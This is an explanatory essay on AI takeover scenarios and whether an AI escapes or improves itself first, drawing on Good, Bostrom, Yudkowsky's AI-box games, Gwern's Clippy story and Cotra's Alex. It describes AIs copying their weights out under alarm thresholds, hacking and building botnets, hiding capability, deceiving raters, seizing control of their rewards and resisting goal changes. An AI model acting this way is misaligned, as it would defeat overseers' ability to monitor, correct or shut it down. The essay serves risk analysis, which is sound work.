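# Escape first or improve first: the order of events in AI takeover scenarios

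## What escape and improvement mean, and the orders in which they can occur

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain so much power that people can no longer correct them or switch them off. None has happened, so most thinking about takeovers takes the form of scenarios, which are written accounts of how one might happen, some with dates and invented company names. Usually the system both escapes its developer's control and becomes much more capable. Scenarios differ on which happens first, and some include only one.

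The order determines whose computers the system runs on while it grows more dangerous. A system that escapes first has to find its own machines, money and time, possibly while people are looking for it, whereas one that improves first uses its developer's machines and money, perhaps with the developer's encouragement. Surveys of AI risk tend to treat the two steps separately. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, lists autonomous replication as a dangerous capability and puts self-improvement under a different heading, among the risks from systems that pursue the wrong goals.

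### Weights, training and inference

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the weights as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Training sets the weights. The model works through examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. Pre-training comes first, takes the most computation, and teaches the model patterns from an enormous body of data. Post-training then refines the model's abilities and behaviour, often by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen data.

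Inference means running the trained model to get answers or actions, and it normally leaves the weights unchanged. Training and inference both use compute, the processing hardware and time that a job takes. Developers usually add software, called scaffolding, that gives the model tools, a memory or a way to split a task between copies of itself. The model and its scaffolding together make up an AI system, and a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision is an agent.

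A model's weights are a file that can be copied to other computers. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission and without paying to train it again.

### What counts as an escape

A system has escaped when it runs, or acts persistently, where its developer can no longer stop it. This definition is deliberately strict. An agent that breaks out of a test environment and uses the internet freely until staff end the run has not yet escaped, though the containment failure may be serious.

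In self-exfiltration, an AI system escapes by copying its own weights to computers that the developer does not control. A model could conceivably reproduce in other ways. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested several, including one in which a model teaches a "child" model from samples of its own output. Small language models could in principle replicate and evolve, but Hintze judges that reproduction by teaching is currently technically and economically infeasible for a large model. A large system would therefore need to copy its weights to escape.

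Escaping is also different from surviving after the escape. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, used the name autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) for the combined abilities to acquire resources, make copies of oneself and cope with new obstacles in the wild. "Adaptation" here means getting around a blocked account or a machine that has gone offline. It does not imply becoming more intelligent, so a system could have ARA for years at a constant level of ability.

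A related term, rogue deployment, applies both inside and outside the developer's systems. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* defines it as any running of a model without the developer's safety measures, which includes a thief running a stolen copy. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defines it more narrowly as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. An internal rogue deployment runs in the developer's own data centres, which the developer can shut down once it notices the deployment. An external one runs on hardware that the developer does not control, so stopping it depends on other people finding the machines and acting.

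An internal rogue deployment is usually not an escape under the definition above, because someone can still cut the power. It becomes one only if the developer has lost that option in practice. Escape also differs from what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a loss of control scenario, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. A system still running on the developer's own servers could fit that description, whereas an escaped copy would not fit it if a cloud company could trace and delete the copy within a week.

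### What counts as improvement

The capability a model gains through ordinary training by its developer does not count as the "improve" step. The model might still turn out to be dangerous, but people choose the data, the objective, the pace and when to stop, and they can test the model before they rely on it.

Self-directed improvement is a gain in capability that the system itself brings about or steers. A rough test is whether the gain would have been different if the system had made different choices. If staff pick the data and goals for a training run and have a model write the code, that is ordinary training with faster programming. If staff instead ask for a better model by Friday, and the system selects the data, runs the experiments and decides which changes to keep, the system is steering with full permission. A system could also steer without permission, by covertly shaping the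 training of its successor. Scenarios differ in whether the steering is authorised, and a developer that looks only for unauthorised activity would miss the authorised kind.

The boundary is getting harder to draw because of AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to research and build better AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, though writing code is different from choosing the direction of the research. But the paper argues that as people do less of the work, they could lose both the opportunities and the expertise to spot problems. If that happens, an outsider can learn little from formal human approval about who is actually directing the research.

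Researchers who build self-improving models use a stricter definition. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires that the learning loop run without continuous human supervision (autonomy) and that each round build on the last (continuity). Other models may still help as teachers or judges. A takeover scenario doesn't strictly need continuity, since a single gain might be enough to defeat a particular safeguard.

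It is also much less than an intelligence explosion, which is very fast capability growth caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Chan and colleagues use the term for years of progress compressed into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for the mathematical case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. The paper's more useful concept is self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without more human researchers or training compute.

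Whether that happens depends on three responses, each measured as the percentage change in one thing that follows a one per cent change in another. Let *d* be the direct effect of better training algorithms on the rate at which researchers find further improvements, with the models' own contribution left out. It is usually small, because the easy discoveries go first. Let *c* be the effect of better algorithms on the capability of the models, and *r* the effect of more capable models on the rate of discovery. Acceleration sustains itself only if

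*d* + (*r* × *c*) > 1.

If *d* were 0.3, for instance, the loop through the models would have to contribute more than 0.7. Below the threshold, a system can keep improving itself, but each round will yield proportionally less. The responses can also shrink along the way. Cunningham and colleagues list shortages of human labour, data, and compute for experiments, inference and training as possible bottlenecks. Self-improvement in a scenario is therefore not enough to imply an explosion.

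### Five possible orders

The two steps can combine in five ways:

- Escape-first: the system leaves the developer's control, secures computers elsewhere, and then improves itself there.
- Improve-first: the system improves inside the developer's infrastructure, and then uses its new abilities to leave.
- Improvement without escape: the system improves inside, gains influence through the work and access that people give it, and never leaves.
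- Escape without improvement: the system leaves and keeps itself running with roughly the abilities it had on the day it left.
- Both at once: some copies leave while others stay, and the two groups work together, the inside copies with the developer's chips and the outside copies beyond its reach.

Real events might not fit these categories neatly. A system could improve slightly before it escapes and much more afterward. Taken literally, that is improve-first, but the label would mislead, because the gain that made the system hard to stop came after the escape. It is more sensible to classify a scenario by where the system is when it makes the gain on which later events depend.

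### What each step needs, and who could notice

*RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), breaks autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining the weights, running them on new computers, obtaining money or compute, and keeping access while evading recapture. The table lists these needs alongside those of improvement. "Inside" means in the developer's data centres, and "outside" means after an escape.

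| Need | To escape by self-exfiltration | To improve | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Essential | Only for methods that change the weights | The developer's security staff |
| Network access | A route out that can carry a very large file | Inside: the internal network. Outside: the internet, to reach machines and data | The developer's network monitors; hosting companies |
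| Money | Enough for the first machines, unless it gets them without paying | Inside: none, since the developer pays. Outside: a continuing income | Banks, payment firms, sellers of computing that check identities |
| Inference compute | Enough to run one copy | Enough to run copies that do research, beyond those busy with other work | The developer's cluster managers; cloud companies |
| Training compute | None | Anything from none to a large cluster for months, depending on the method | Inside: researchers and budget holders. Outside: cloud companies and owners of large chip clusters |
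| Research skill | Mostly computer security and system administration | Machine-learning research, more of it for the costlier methods | Evaluators who test for these skills in advance |
| Secrecy | Until a copy runs elsewhere, and then from anyone who could shut it down | Inside: none for work that the developer ordered, though the system may have to hide its aims. Outside: throughout | Staff and monitoring software that read the system's logs; outside investigators |

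The right-hand column is lopsided. An escaping system crosses a boundary at a particular moment and soon comes into contact with strangers who have their own reasons to check its identity. Redwood Research thinks weights leaving a data centre might be really easy to detect, for instance with limits on uploads. The models AISI tested failed completely at a simulated identity check, although AISI expected newer image generators to change that.

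Improvement inside the company looks like ordinary work. The people in a position to notice it all work for that company, which wants better models and may welcome the change. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use the relevant systems internally first, so they could substantially automate AI research without anyone outside seeing it.

### Ways to improve a system, from cheapest to dearest

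How much a system can improve with a given number of chips depends on the method. The least demanding methods leave the weights unchanged and instead improve the prompts, tools or scaffolding. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) compared such techniques by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain. On many tests, prompting a model to reason step by step helped as much as a more than ninefold increase in training compute, and it needed no training. However, it used about ten times as much compute at inference, and some scaffolds that search through many lines of reasoning used about a hundred times as much. A system with few chips can use all of these techniques, but at the hundredfold rate it gets one answer from hardware that could have produced a hundred plain ones. The gains were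 also often limited to particular kinds of task.

Fine-tuning costs more, but still far less than the original training. Davidson and colleagues say it typically costs less than 1% as much as pre-training and sometimes less than 0.01%, though a few techniques cost 2 to 10%. They cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Newer models may cost far more to train, which would raise these sums.

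*PostTrainBench* (2026) directly tests what an agent can do at this level with one chip. An agent has ten hours on a single high-end processor to post-train a small model that has only been through pre-training. In the first results, the best agent brought such models to an average score of 23.2%, against 51.1% for the versions that the models' makers had post-trained. *TrainExplorer* (2026), which adds a planning stage based on a library of over 300 research papers and changes one component at a time, raised the average from 7.5% to 39.0%. Its models beat the makers' versions by 92% to 85% on a test of calling software tools, but scored 11.4% on competition mathematics, against 29.2% for the makers' versions.

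These numbers show that a system with few chips can fine-tune models, at least small ones. But the agents were training other models, not improving themselves. Those models had between 1.7 and 4 billion weights, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), while the agents were much larger and ran on other machines. To improve itself this way, an escaped frontier system would need enough hardware to fine-tune a model its own size while also keeping itself running.

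Better training algorithms come next. The compute they require is hard to state because coming up with an idea takes almost none, while testing it can take a great deal. By one measure from Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by a factor of 700. A system with few chips could run small experiments in search of such advances. Chan and colleagues consider it an open question whether small experiments reveal what works at frontier scale, though they note that extrapolation from very small scales already works in some cases. Even a correct discovery doesn't improve the system's own weights until someone trains a model with it. How much this handicaps an escaped system is disputed.

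A new large training run can produce the broadest gains, since extra pre-training tends to help across many tasks, but a system with few chips cannot carry one out. Frontier runs can take three months or more on hardware that only a few organisations possess. A developer's data centres already have that hardware, and the next run is probably already scheduled. A system outside them would have to buy, rent or seize the same capacity and keep it for months without anyone asking what it was for.

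## Early accounts: improvement in confinement, then escape (1965–2018)

In most of the best-known accounts of AI takeover from before large language models, the AI improves before it escapes, though the earliest account contains no escape. The writers had no self-improving system to study, so they reasoned from what greater intelligence might achieve. They also pictured AI as a program that could edit itself, which largely explains why they put improvement first.

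### An explosion without an escape

The improvement step comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician Irving John Good. Good described an ultraintelligent machine as one that would far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, which could design better ones still, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that people would never need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

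Good does not mention escape in this argument. He raises control only in that last condition, and he does not describe what would happen if the condition were not met. His reasoning applies equally to a machine in a locked room and one on an open network.

In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then paying for one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more, a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. The machine would therefore direct the improvement with full human permission. Good foresaw that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement, but he treated this as an obstacle to progress rather than a danger, and suggested letting the machine improve itself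 instead, for example by becoming larger.

The closest thing to an escape in the 1962 essay is a successful negotiation between two machines. If America and Russia each built a machine, Good expected the two machines to meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and decide to merge. He thought this might lead to world government. In the long run he wanted only one such "oracle", controlled by the United Nations, and he guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

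Escape came into the discussion later, as something that superior intelligence would make easy. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good's passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and argued that confining a superhuman machine would be impossible in practice. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely devise helpful advice that would incidentally free them. In this comparison, the prisoner already thinks far faster than the captors before trying to escape.

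### The AI-box experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had led the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, tried to test a claim of this kind. A popular plan was to keep a new AI in sealed hardware, let it communicate only with its programmers through one text channel, and release it once they were convinced that it was safe. Yudkowsky replied that a mind both faster and better than a human one would persuade someone to let it out. Since no such mind existed, he played the part of the AI himself.

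Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in March 2002, and David McFadzean in July. Each talked with Yudkowsky in a private chat channel for at least two hours and could either release the "AI" or refuse. Yudkowsky would owe Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they didn't release it. After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote rules for later players. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but can answer with logic, illogic or plain refusal, and has the last word in any dispute about the rules. Both players keep everything except the outcome secret.

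Yudkowsky got out both times, though he estimated that the second game took about four hours. When a member of his mailing list asked to see the conversations, he refused because he didn't want readers to find the argument that had worked and decide it would never have worked on them. According to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*, which quotes him, he later played three more games, winning one and losing two.

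This is weak evidence, and Yudkowsky described the results as "strictly anecdotal". There were five games, all the players were human, and outsiders cannot check what happened. He also chose opponents who advocated AI boxes and said they could not imagine being persuaded, so the results may not carry over to people with other views. The rules probably make escape harder than it would be in reality in some ways and easier in others. A real system could offer bribes, hand over a dangerous blueprint, or try to persuade a night janitor with a telephone. But a real developer could require a committee to agree, while the rules allow only one gatekeeper, who may not consult friends.

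The games give some reason to doubt people who are certain they would not let an AI out. Yudkowsky intended them as an answer to those who planned to build an AI and confine it until it convinced them of its good intentions. The games provide no evidence on whether a system would improve before it escaped, because they begin with a superior mind already in the box.

Yudkowsky later set out the wider argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each fission sets off, on average, even slightly more than one further fission, and dies away if the average is below one. Similarly, a program that had improved slowly for years might cross a threshold and then improve very quickly, with little in its earlier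 behaviour to warn its programmers.

In the chapter's takeover scenario, the AI already has an internet connection, so there is no gatekeeper. It works out how to design DNA that will produce proteins with chosen functions, then emails the sequences to commercial laboratories. Through payment, blackmail or deception, it gets someone to mix the vials that the laboratories send. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones. The AI still needs a human to act in the physical world, but that person needn't know an AI is involved. Improvement still has to come first, because the plan depends on a scientific ability that no human team had at the time.

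### Bostrom's four phases

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the order its most detailed form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His takeover scenario, in the book's sixth chapter, has four phases:

1. Pre-criticality. Researchers create a seed AI, meaning a system that can improve its own intelligence. Human programmers do most of the work at first, and the system gradually does more of it.
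2. Recursive self-improvement. The seed AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are. Each gain now makes it better at producing the next one, and an intelligence explosion follows. By the end of this phase the system is "strongly superintelligent".
3. Covert preparation. The AI makes a long-term plan, hides how capable it has become and may pretend to be docile. If its developers have confined it to an isolated computer, it talks its way to an internet connection or hacks its way out.
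4. Overt implementation. The AI no longer needs secrecy and pursues its goals openly. It might begin with a "strike" that kills humanity, or, if nobody can interfere with it, build over the Earth's surface and destroy people's habitat along the way.

The escape comes in the third phase, after the intelligence explosion, and is optional. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide written for an online reading group, summarises Bostrom as having the AI escape human control "if need be", which matches the book's conditional wording. A system with a network connection from the start could go straight to its preparations.

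By the time it leaves, the AI has six abilities that Bostrom calls superpowers: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system has the hacking superpower, for example, only if it is substantially better at hacking than the rest of civilisation combined. So when the AI breaks out of its box, it is a better hacker than all the world's security experts working together, and they could do little about the escape even if they noticed it.

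Bostrom says the AI may increase its lead after it escapes, because spreading over the internet may give it more hardware and knowledge. The scenario is still improve-first, because the AI makes the decisive gain while confined. It leaves mainly to act on the world. Bostrom thinks it would need very little for this, and that one pliable accomplice who can do physical work would probably be enough to complete the preparations.

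Bostrom suggests that if a confined AI is not yet good enough at persuasion or hacking to get out, it might first need to improve itself until it is. This makes the order look more like an effect of the box than a prediction about what an AI would prefer. Only a much-improved system could leave a strong box, so improvement would come first, but a much less capable system could leave a weak one, and the order could reverse. Bostrom also mentions a system that is good at strategy but not at AI research. It could arrange for human researchers to concentrate their efforts on it, and so be improved without leaving the box or breaking any rule.

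### Why growth did not seem to require more computers

These scenarios assume that an AI improves by changing itself, for example by modifying its own code. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, lists among the core beliefs that Bostrom and Yudkowsky share the idea that superintelligence will very likely come from such self-improving machines. Goertzel, who builds AI systems and has known both men for years, traces the idea to an essay that Yudkowsky first wrote in 1996 and has since partly repudiated.

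The 1996 essay contains two versions of the explosion, and only one of them would work on a sealed computer. In the hardware version, computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Once AIs do the research, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ...), after which the formula gives infinite speed. But somebody has to manufacture each new generation of chips, so a sealed computer could not complete this process. In the software version, an AI reprograms itself to run faster or smarter, which requires only the machine it is already on.

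Bostrom's seed AI fits the software version. When such a program finds a better algorithm, it can replace the old code and restart, so it benefits from the improvement almost immediately. A large neural network, by contrast, needs a new training run first. If a program is limited mainly by its code, more computers are useful but not essential, so an AI gains little by risking an early escape.

Good had imagined something closer to today's neural networks. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, and the machine he described in 1962 learned by demonstration and reinforcement, as a baby does. It would improve by being made larger, which would take money and builders. His intelligence explosion therefore depends on people being willing to keep supplying hardware. Later writers introduced the picture of a lone program on modest hardware, and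 even Yudkowsky moved away from it in the scenario he published with Nate Soares in 2025.

### Could one isolated project outrun the world?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disputed the improvement step itself. He and Yudkowsky debated it in blog posts in 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for the sudden takeoff of a single AI.

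Hanson argued that progress mostly comes from many small innovations, which many groups make and then sell, share or copy. A project that works alone lacks the discoveries its competitors get from one another. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, quotes a 2014 post in which Hanson described intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks by having many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". Hanson therefore saw no plausible way for one project to raise its intelligence vastly faster than the rest of the world.

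Yudkowsky thought the one place to improve intelligence was the general design of the mind. Human brains differ little from chimpanzee brains, yet the difference gave humans an advantage in nearly everything at once. An AI that could rework its own design might make a similar jump, and it would have no reason to share the result.

Bostrom's formula for the speed of a takeoff helps to locate the disagreement. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimisation power, which is the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, which is how hard the system is to improve:

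*rate of improvement* = *optimisation power* ÷ *recalcitrance*

The effort to improve an AI system comes partly from the system itself and partly from its developers and the outside world. Grace (2014) explains in *Superintelligence 6* that the feedback loop starts at a "crossover" point, when much of this effort comes from the AI. If the system then supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, its growth depends on recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it further. Intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant, but only linearly if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, the formula reaches infinity in a finite time.

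Hanson objected to the numerator, doubting that one system's effort would ever outweigh what the world as a whole contributes. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage also quotes, questioned the denominator. He saw good mathematical reasons why AI research might one day face a wall of exponentially growing complexity, though he added that nobody knew enough to do more than guess. Katja Grace, who wrote the reading-group guide, was not persuaded by Bostrom's argument for a fast takeoff. She found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology, a rough measure of effort, reliably speeds up its progress.

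None of them could measure these quantities for a self-improving AI in 2008 or 2014. But Hanson's argument matters for the order of events even if he was only partly right. If a system needs other people's discoveries to improve, a confined AI would fall behind connected ones, and its developers would have a commercial reason to open the box long before the AI could force it open. Hanson expected many systems to grow together with the wider economy, with no single one breaking away, so his argument does not support the escape-first order either.

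### Containment in a fault tree, and systems of lesser ability

By the late 2010s researchers had started to examine the steps in these stories separately. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2017), Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, who study catastrophic risks, used a fault tree, a diagram engineers draw to analyse accidents. The accident goes at the top and the events that could cause it go below, joined by an AND where all of them have to occur and by an OR where any one is enough.

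Barrett and Baum limited their tree to superintelligence that arises through recursive self-improvement. One main branch covers how an AI might take off and gain decisive power, and the other covers why it might then act catastrophically, for instance because people had failed to make its goals safe. The tree includes containment failure as a condition alongside the takeoff, so successful containment would prevent the catastrophe even if the AI's goals were bad. The paper provides a structure for estimating the risk but does not estimate it.

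A fault tree shows which failures have to coincide, but it need not show when each one happens. This one reflects the improve-first order mainly because it covers only AI that recursively improves itself. Timing still affects the probabilities that someone might assign to the failures. If a takeoff, a containment failure and unsafe goals each had a probability of one half and were independent, all three would coincide one time in eight. But Yudkowsky's argument about the box implies that they are not independent. If a takeoff made containment failure practically certain, the box would add almost no protection, and the probability of all three would rise to one in four.

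Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) drops the requirement for a takeoff. It argues that there are many separate routes to disaster, any one of which could be enough. Bostrom had concentrated on a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to dominate the world completely. Sotala added a "major strategic advantage", enough power to cause a global catastrophe. An AI might reach this lower level through unusual skill in one field, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or manipulating people, while remaining unremarkable in others.

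Sotala also listed ways such a system could gain autonomy. It might break out or talk its way out, as in the older stories. People might also release it on purpose. A company whose staff approve every decision works more slowly than a rival that lets its AI act alone, so competition gives companies a reason to remove those controls. Some people might free an AI because they are certain it is safe or think it wrong to keep it captive, and criminals might free one for their own reasons. An AI might even gain effective control while still confined, if people came to follow its advice routinely.

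This list removes much of the reason for expecting improvement to come first. A system that people release needs no superhuman skill to get out, so it could leave early and improve later or not at all. A system whose advice people always follow may never need to leave. The chapter does not show how likely each of Sotala's routes is. The route that relies on competition seems the most plausible, because it requires nothing unusual of the AI or the people who run it.

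### Confinement, and the right goals before the first run

The improve-first order led people to concentrate on the period before an AI becomes powerful. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already written that an explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, turned this into a research programme and proposed a design for an AI with benevolent goals.

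In Bostrom's account, developers have to get an AI's goals right before the intelligence explosion, while human programmers still do most of the work on the AI, because they cannot dependably fix the goals later. An AI with nearly any final goal has a reason to stop people from changing that goal, since a changed AI would no longer pursue it. During the covert phase, it can also behave well for as long as its developers are testing it. A developer who discovers a mistake after the explosion therefore faces a system that resists correction and is far more capable than its guards.

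Confinement was the other recommendation, though the people who worked hardest on the problem trusted it least. Some proposed an oracle, an AI that would only answer questions. Bostrom examined oracles and other options and found, as Brundage reports, that most of the intuitively appealing approaches were surprisingly dangerous. The better ones were not close to usable. A box still makes sense early on, when the AI is weaker than the people guarding it and an escape attempt would probably fail. Its value declines as the AI improves and, according to the AI-box argument, eventually reaches zero.

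The same reasoning left little to do after an escape. If the AI that gets out can already outwit everyone, there is no point in preparing to trace its copies or cut off its money, which policymakers now have to consider. Goertzel thought the whole approach exaggerated the danger. He accepted that the arguments had some logical foundation, but complained that Bostrom and Yudkowsky often treated the worst case as likely when they had shown only that it was possible. He also objected to a conclusion he found in both writers, that it may be best for a small elite group to develop advanced AI in secret.

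## Large neural networks split the story in two (2021–2023)

By 2021 the most capable AI systems were large neural networks, which did not fit the old idea of a program that improves by editing its own code. Rewriting the code that runs a language model mostly makes the model faster or cheaper to run. A large gain in ability usually takes another long training run on chips that the developer owns or rents, so a network could become much more capable only if someone gave it a data centre or it seized one.

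Escape, meanwhile, became easier to imagine. Earlier writers had been vague about what would escape. A neural network could escape as a copied file, leaving the original in place, so the developer might not notice. Training also gives a model skills before it does anything to improve itself. A network that has learned to program from millions of examples has probably also learned something about breaking into computers.

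Escape and improvement thus became separate steps. A system that sought more ability had a reason to stay near the chips, but it might also be able to escape early, with whatever abilities it had gained in training. In 2022, two writers each worked out one of these possibilities in detail.

### Clippy: out on the first night

The fullest escape-first story is *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) by Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who wanted to imagine a sudden takeover that relied only on known kinds of neural network and known effects of scale. A researcher at MoogleBook, a fictional company, starts a training run to satisfy a reviewer and goes out drinking. The run evolves a system named HQU, which practises on simulated games, text, programming problems and live websites. The researcher has kept the run below 50,000 petaflop-days (a petaflop-day is a day of computing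 at a thousand trillion operations a second) because a larger one would require a month's notice and an ethics board's approval.

By three in the morning HQU programs as well as the top one per cent of people and has formed a concept of itself as an agent in the world. It gets its motive from a training text, a dialogue with Clippy, a fictional AI that turns on people to make paperclips. HQU notices that Clippy's circumstances match its own and assigns a tiny probability to being Clippy. It also works out that Clippy, once in control of its own computers, could set its reward as high as it liked. The possible reward is so large that even a tiny probability begins to affect HQU's choices, and each Clippy-like choice is more evidence that it is Clippy.

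Nearly all of this counts as ordinary training by the developer, although it comes close to self-improvement because the run teaches HQU how to learn. Then, while the researcher is still asleep, HQU finds a badly built website among its training tasks, breaks into the server behind it and copies its weights there. The transfer is about 50 terabytes, too small to trigger MoogleBook's alarms.

The escape itself creates a reason to hurry. Clippy, as the system now is, cannot tell whether anyone has noticed. Lying low for years would give it the best odds if nobody had, but only one copy exists, and a single shutdown would finish it. It decides to move fast and gathers computing power in stages:

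| When | Where the computing power comes from | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| First night | One hacked cloud machine | Running slowly, and breaking into more machines with standard hacking tools |
| The weekend | Rented cloud capacity, which it pays for by exploiting a flaw in a cryptocurrency | Planning, and searching for software flaws |
| Sunday and Monday | About a billion devices, through a flaw in the Linux operating system | Hacking, manipulating people online, research on AI |
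| Tuesday to Thursday | About half of those devices | Training a successor, Clippy2 |

The connections between the rented machines are too slow for training a new model, so Clippy runs its existing model on more than a hundred times as much hardware and searches through more plans and source code. In the story, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 200 points on the Elo scale used in chess, enough to raise an even chance of winning to about three in four.

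The ending depends on a later gain, which does require a training run. The run produces Clippy2, which is a thousand times larger than Clippy and matches the best human minds at almost everything. Gwern concedes that even the largest botnet, a network of hijacked machines, would normally take so long to finish such a run that people would shut it down first. But by then Clippy has done more research on scaling than humanity has, and has found a training method that finishes decades of work in days.

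The plot therefore depends on training efficiently across hundreds of millions of scattered devices, and the main difficulty is their slow connections. A home line that uploads 100 megabits a second would take about 46 days to send 50 terabytes once, and Clippy2 is far bigger than that. Real methods partly avoid this delay by exchanging updates rarely and compressing them. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion weights, over the internet on data-centre chips in several countries. Training a frontier model on hijacked home computers would be far harder, and Gwern's three-day run looks implausible without the invented method.

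However, Clippy is dangerous before it has a successor. By Monday it has taken over a billion devices, turned people against one another online and destroyed the government supercomputer that detected it. Even if a reader doubts the training run and leaves it out, the story still describes a serious case of escape without improvement.

### Alex: power through assigned work

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Ajeya Cotra imagined a company, Magma, that gives its system what Clippy had to steal. Magma trains a model named Alex on a wide range of difficult tasks, partly by having people rate its work. During this lab phase, Alex has no direct access to the internet, and engineers can easily shut it down or restore an older version. Magma then deploys many copies to do research in fields such as chip design, biotechnology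 and machine learning itself.

Alex is already deceptive by then because its raters make systematic mistakes. A model that understands those mistakes can sometimes score higher by misleading the raters than by being honest, and training strengthens whatever scores higher. Alex learns to appear safe at all times and to cheat when that raises its score, which does limited damage in the lab.

Deployment makes the same behaviour far more dangerous. Copies of Alex increase the supply of first-rate researchers by orders of magnitude and produce decades' worth of innovation in months. People still reward Alex when results look good, but they understand less and less of how it gets them, and the copies gain power as they work. Eventually Alex can get more reward by taking permanent control of the rewards than by pleasing anyone. Cotra thinks taking control would also serve Alex if it had learned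 some other goal, since it would gain security and resources. If Magma catches and punishes an early attempt, Alex probably learns to be more patient.

This scenario involves improvement without escape, at least until the takeover. No copy of Alex has to steal its weights or hide on a stranger's server, because Magma deploys the copies and pays for the chips. Machine-learning research is one of Alex's duties, so Alex can help to improve AI systems with full permission. By the end nobody can stop Alex, which would meet the definition of an escape, but this loss of control is a result of the takeover rather than a step towards it.

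Cotra concluded that a takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, if this kind of training scales far enough to automate science, and if safety work covers everyday misbehaviour but not the danger of a takeover. She wanted to see what would happen if companies took only the obvious precautions, and did not claim that they would really be so reckless. Her own best guess was a slower process, in which models specialise more and improve over many years of use.

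Alex's story is technically easier to believe than Clippy's because it needs no invented training method, but it depends more on how people behave. Magma's staff must keep extending Alex's access while they understand less of what it does, and nobody with the authority to stop the deployment can do so in time. Commercial pressure makes that fairly plausible, though the story would not fit a company that audited its research closely or went more slowly.

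Both stories still contain a dramatic jump in capability. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had already argued, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), that a catastrophe does not require one. His argument concerns systems that can make and carry out plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform people at important tasks such as research, hacking or persuasion. Such systems would be useful, so many organisations might deploy them. If it is hard to give them the right goals, some may seek power in ways that nobody intended, and people may fail to correct the problem before it becomes permanent. The harm could come from many systems in many places, all produced by ordinary training, without an intelligence explosion or a single system that improves itself.

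### Whether a human-level system has to leave

Escape might matter more if a system can be dangerous without improving itself, because a system of roughly human ability could not easily resist a developer who wanted to switch it off. *AI Takeover Scenario with Scaled LLMs*, an online scenario written after ChatGPT's release, reaches this conclusion. In it, a company also named Magma trains a language model to make money, first in a simulation and then by running a real firm. The model is superhuman at hacking, partly because Magma has trained it to find faults in the company's own defences. It discovers that robbing small banks makes more money than anything else it has tried, and training reinforces this behaviour.

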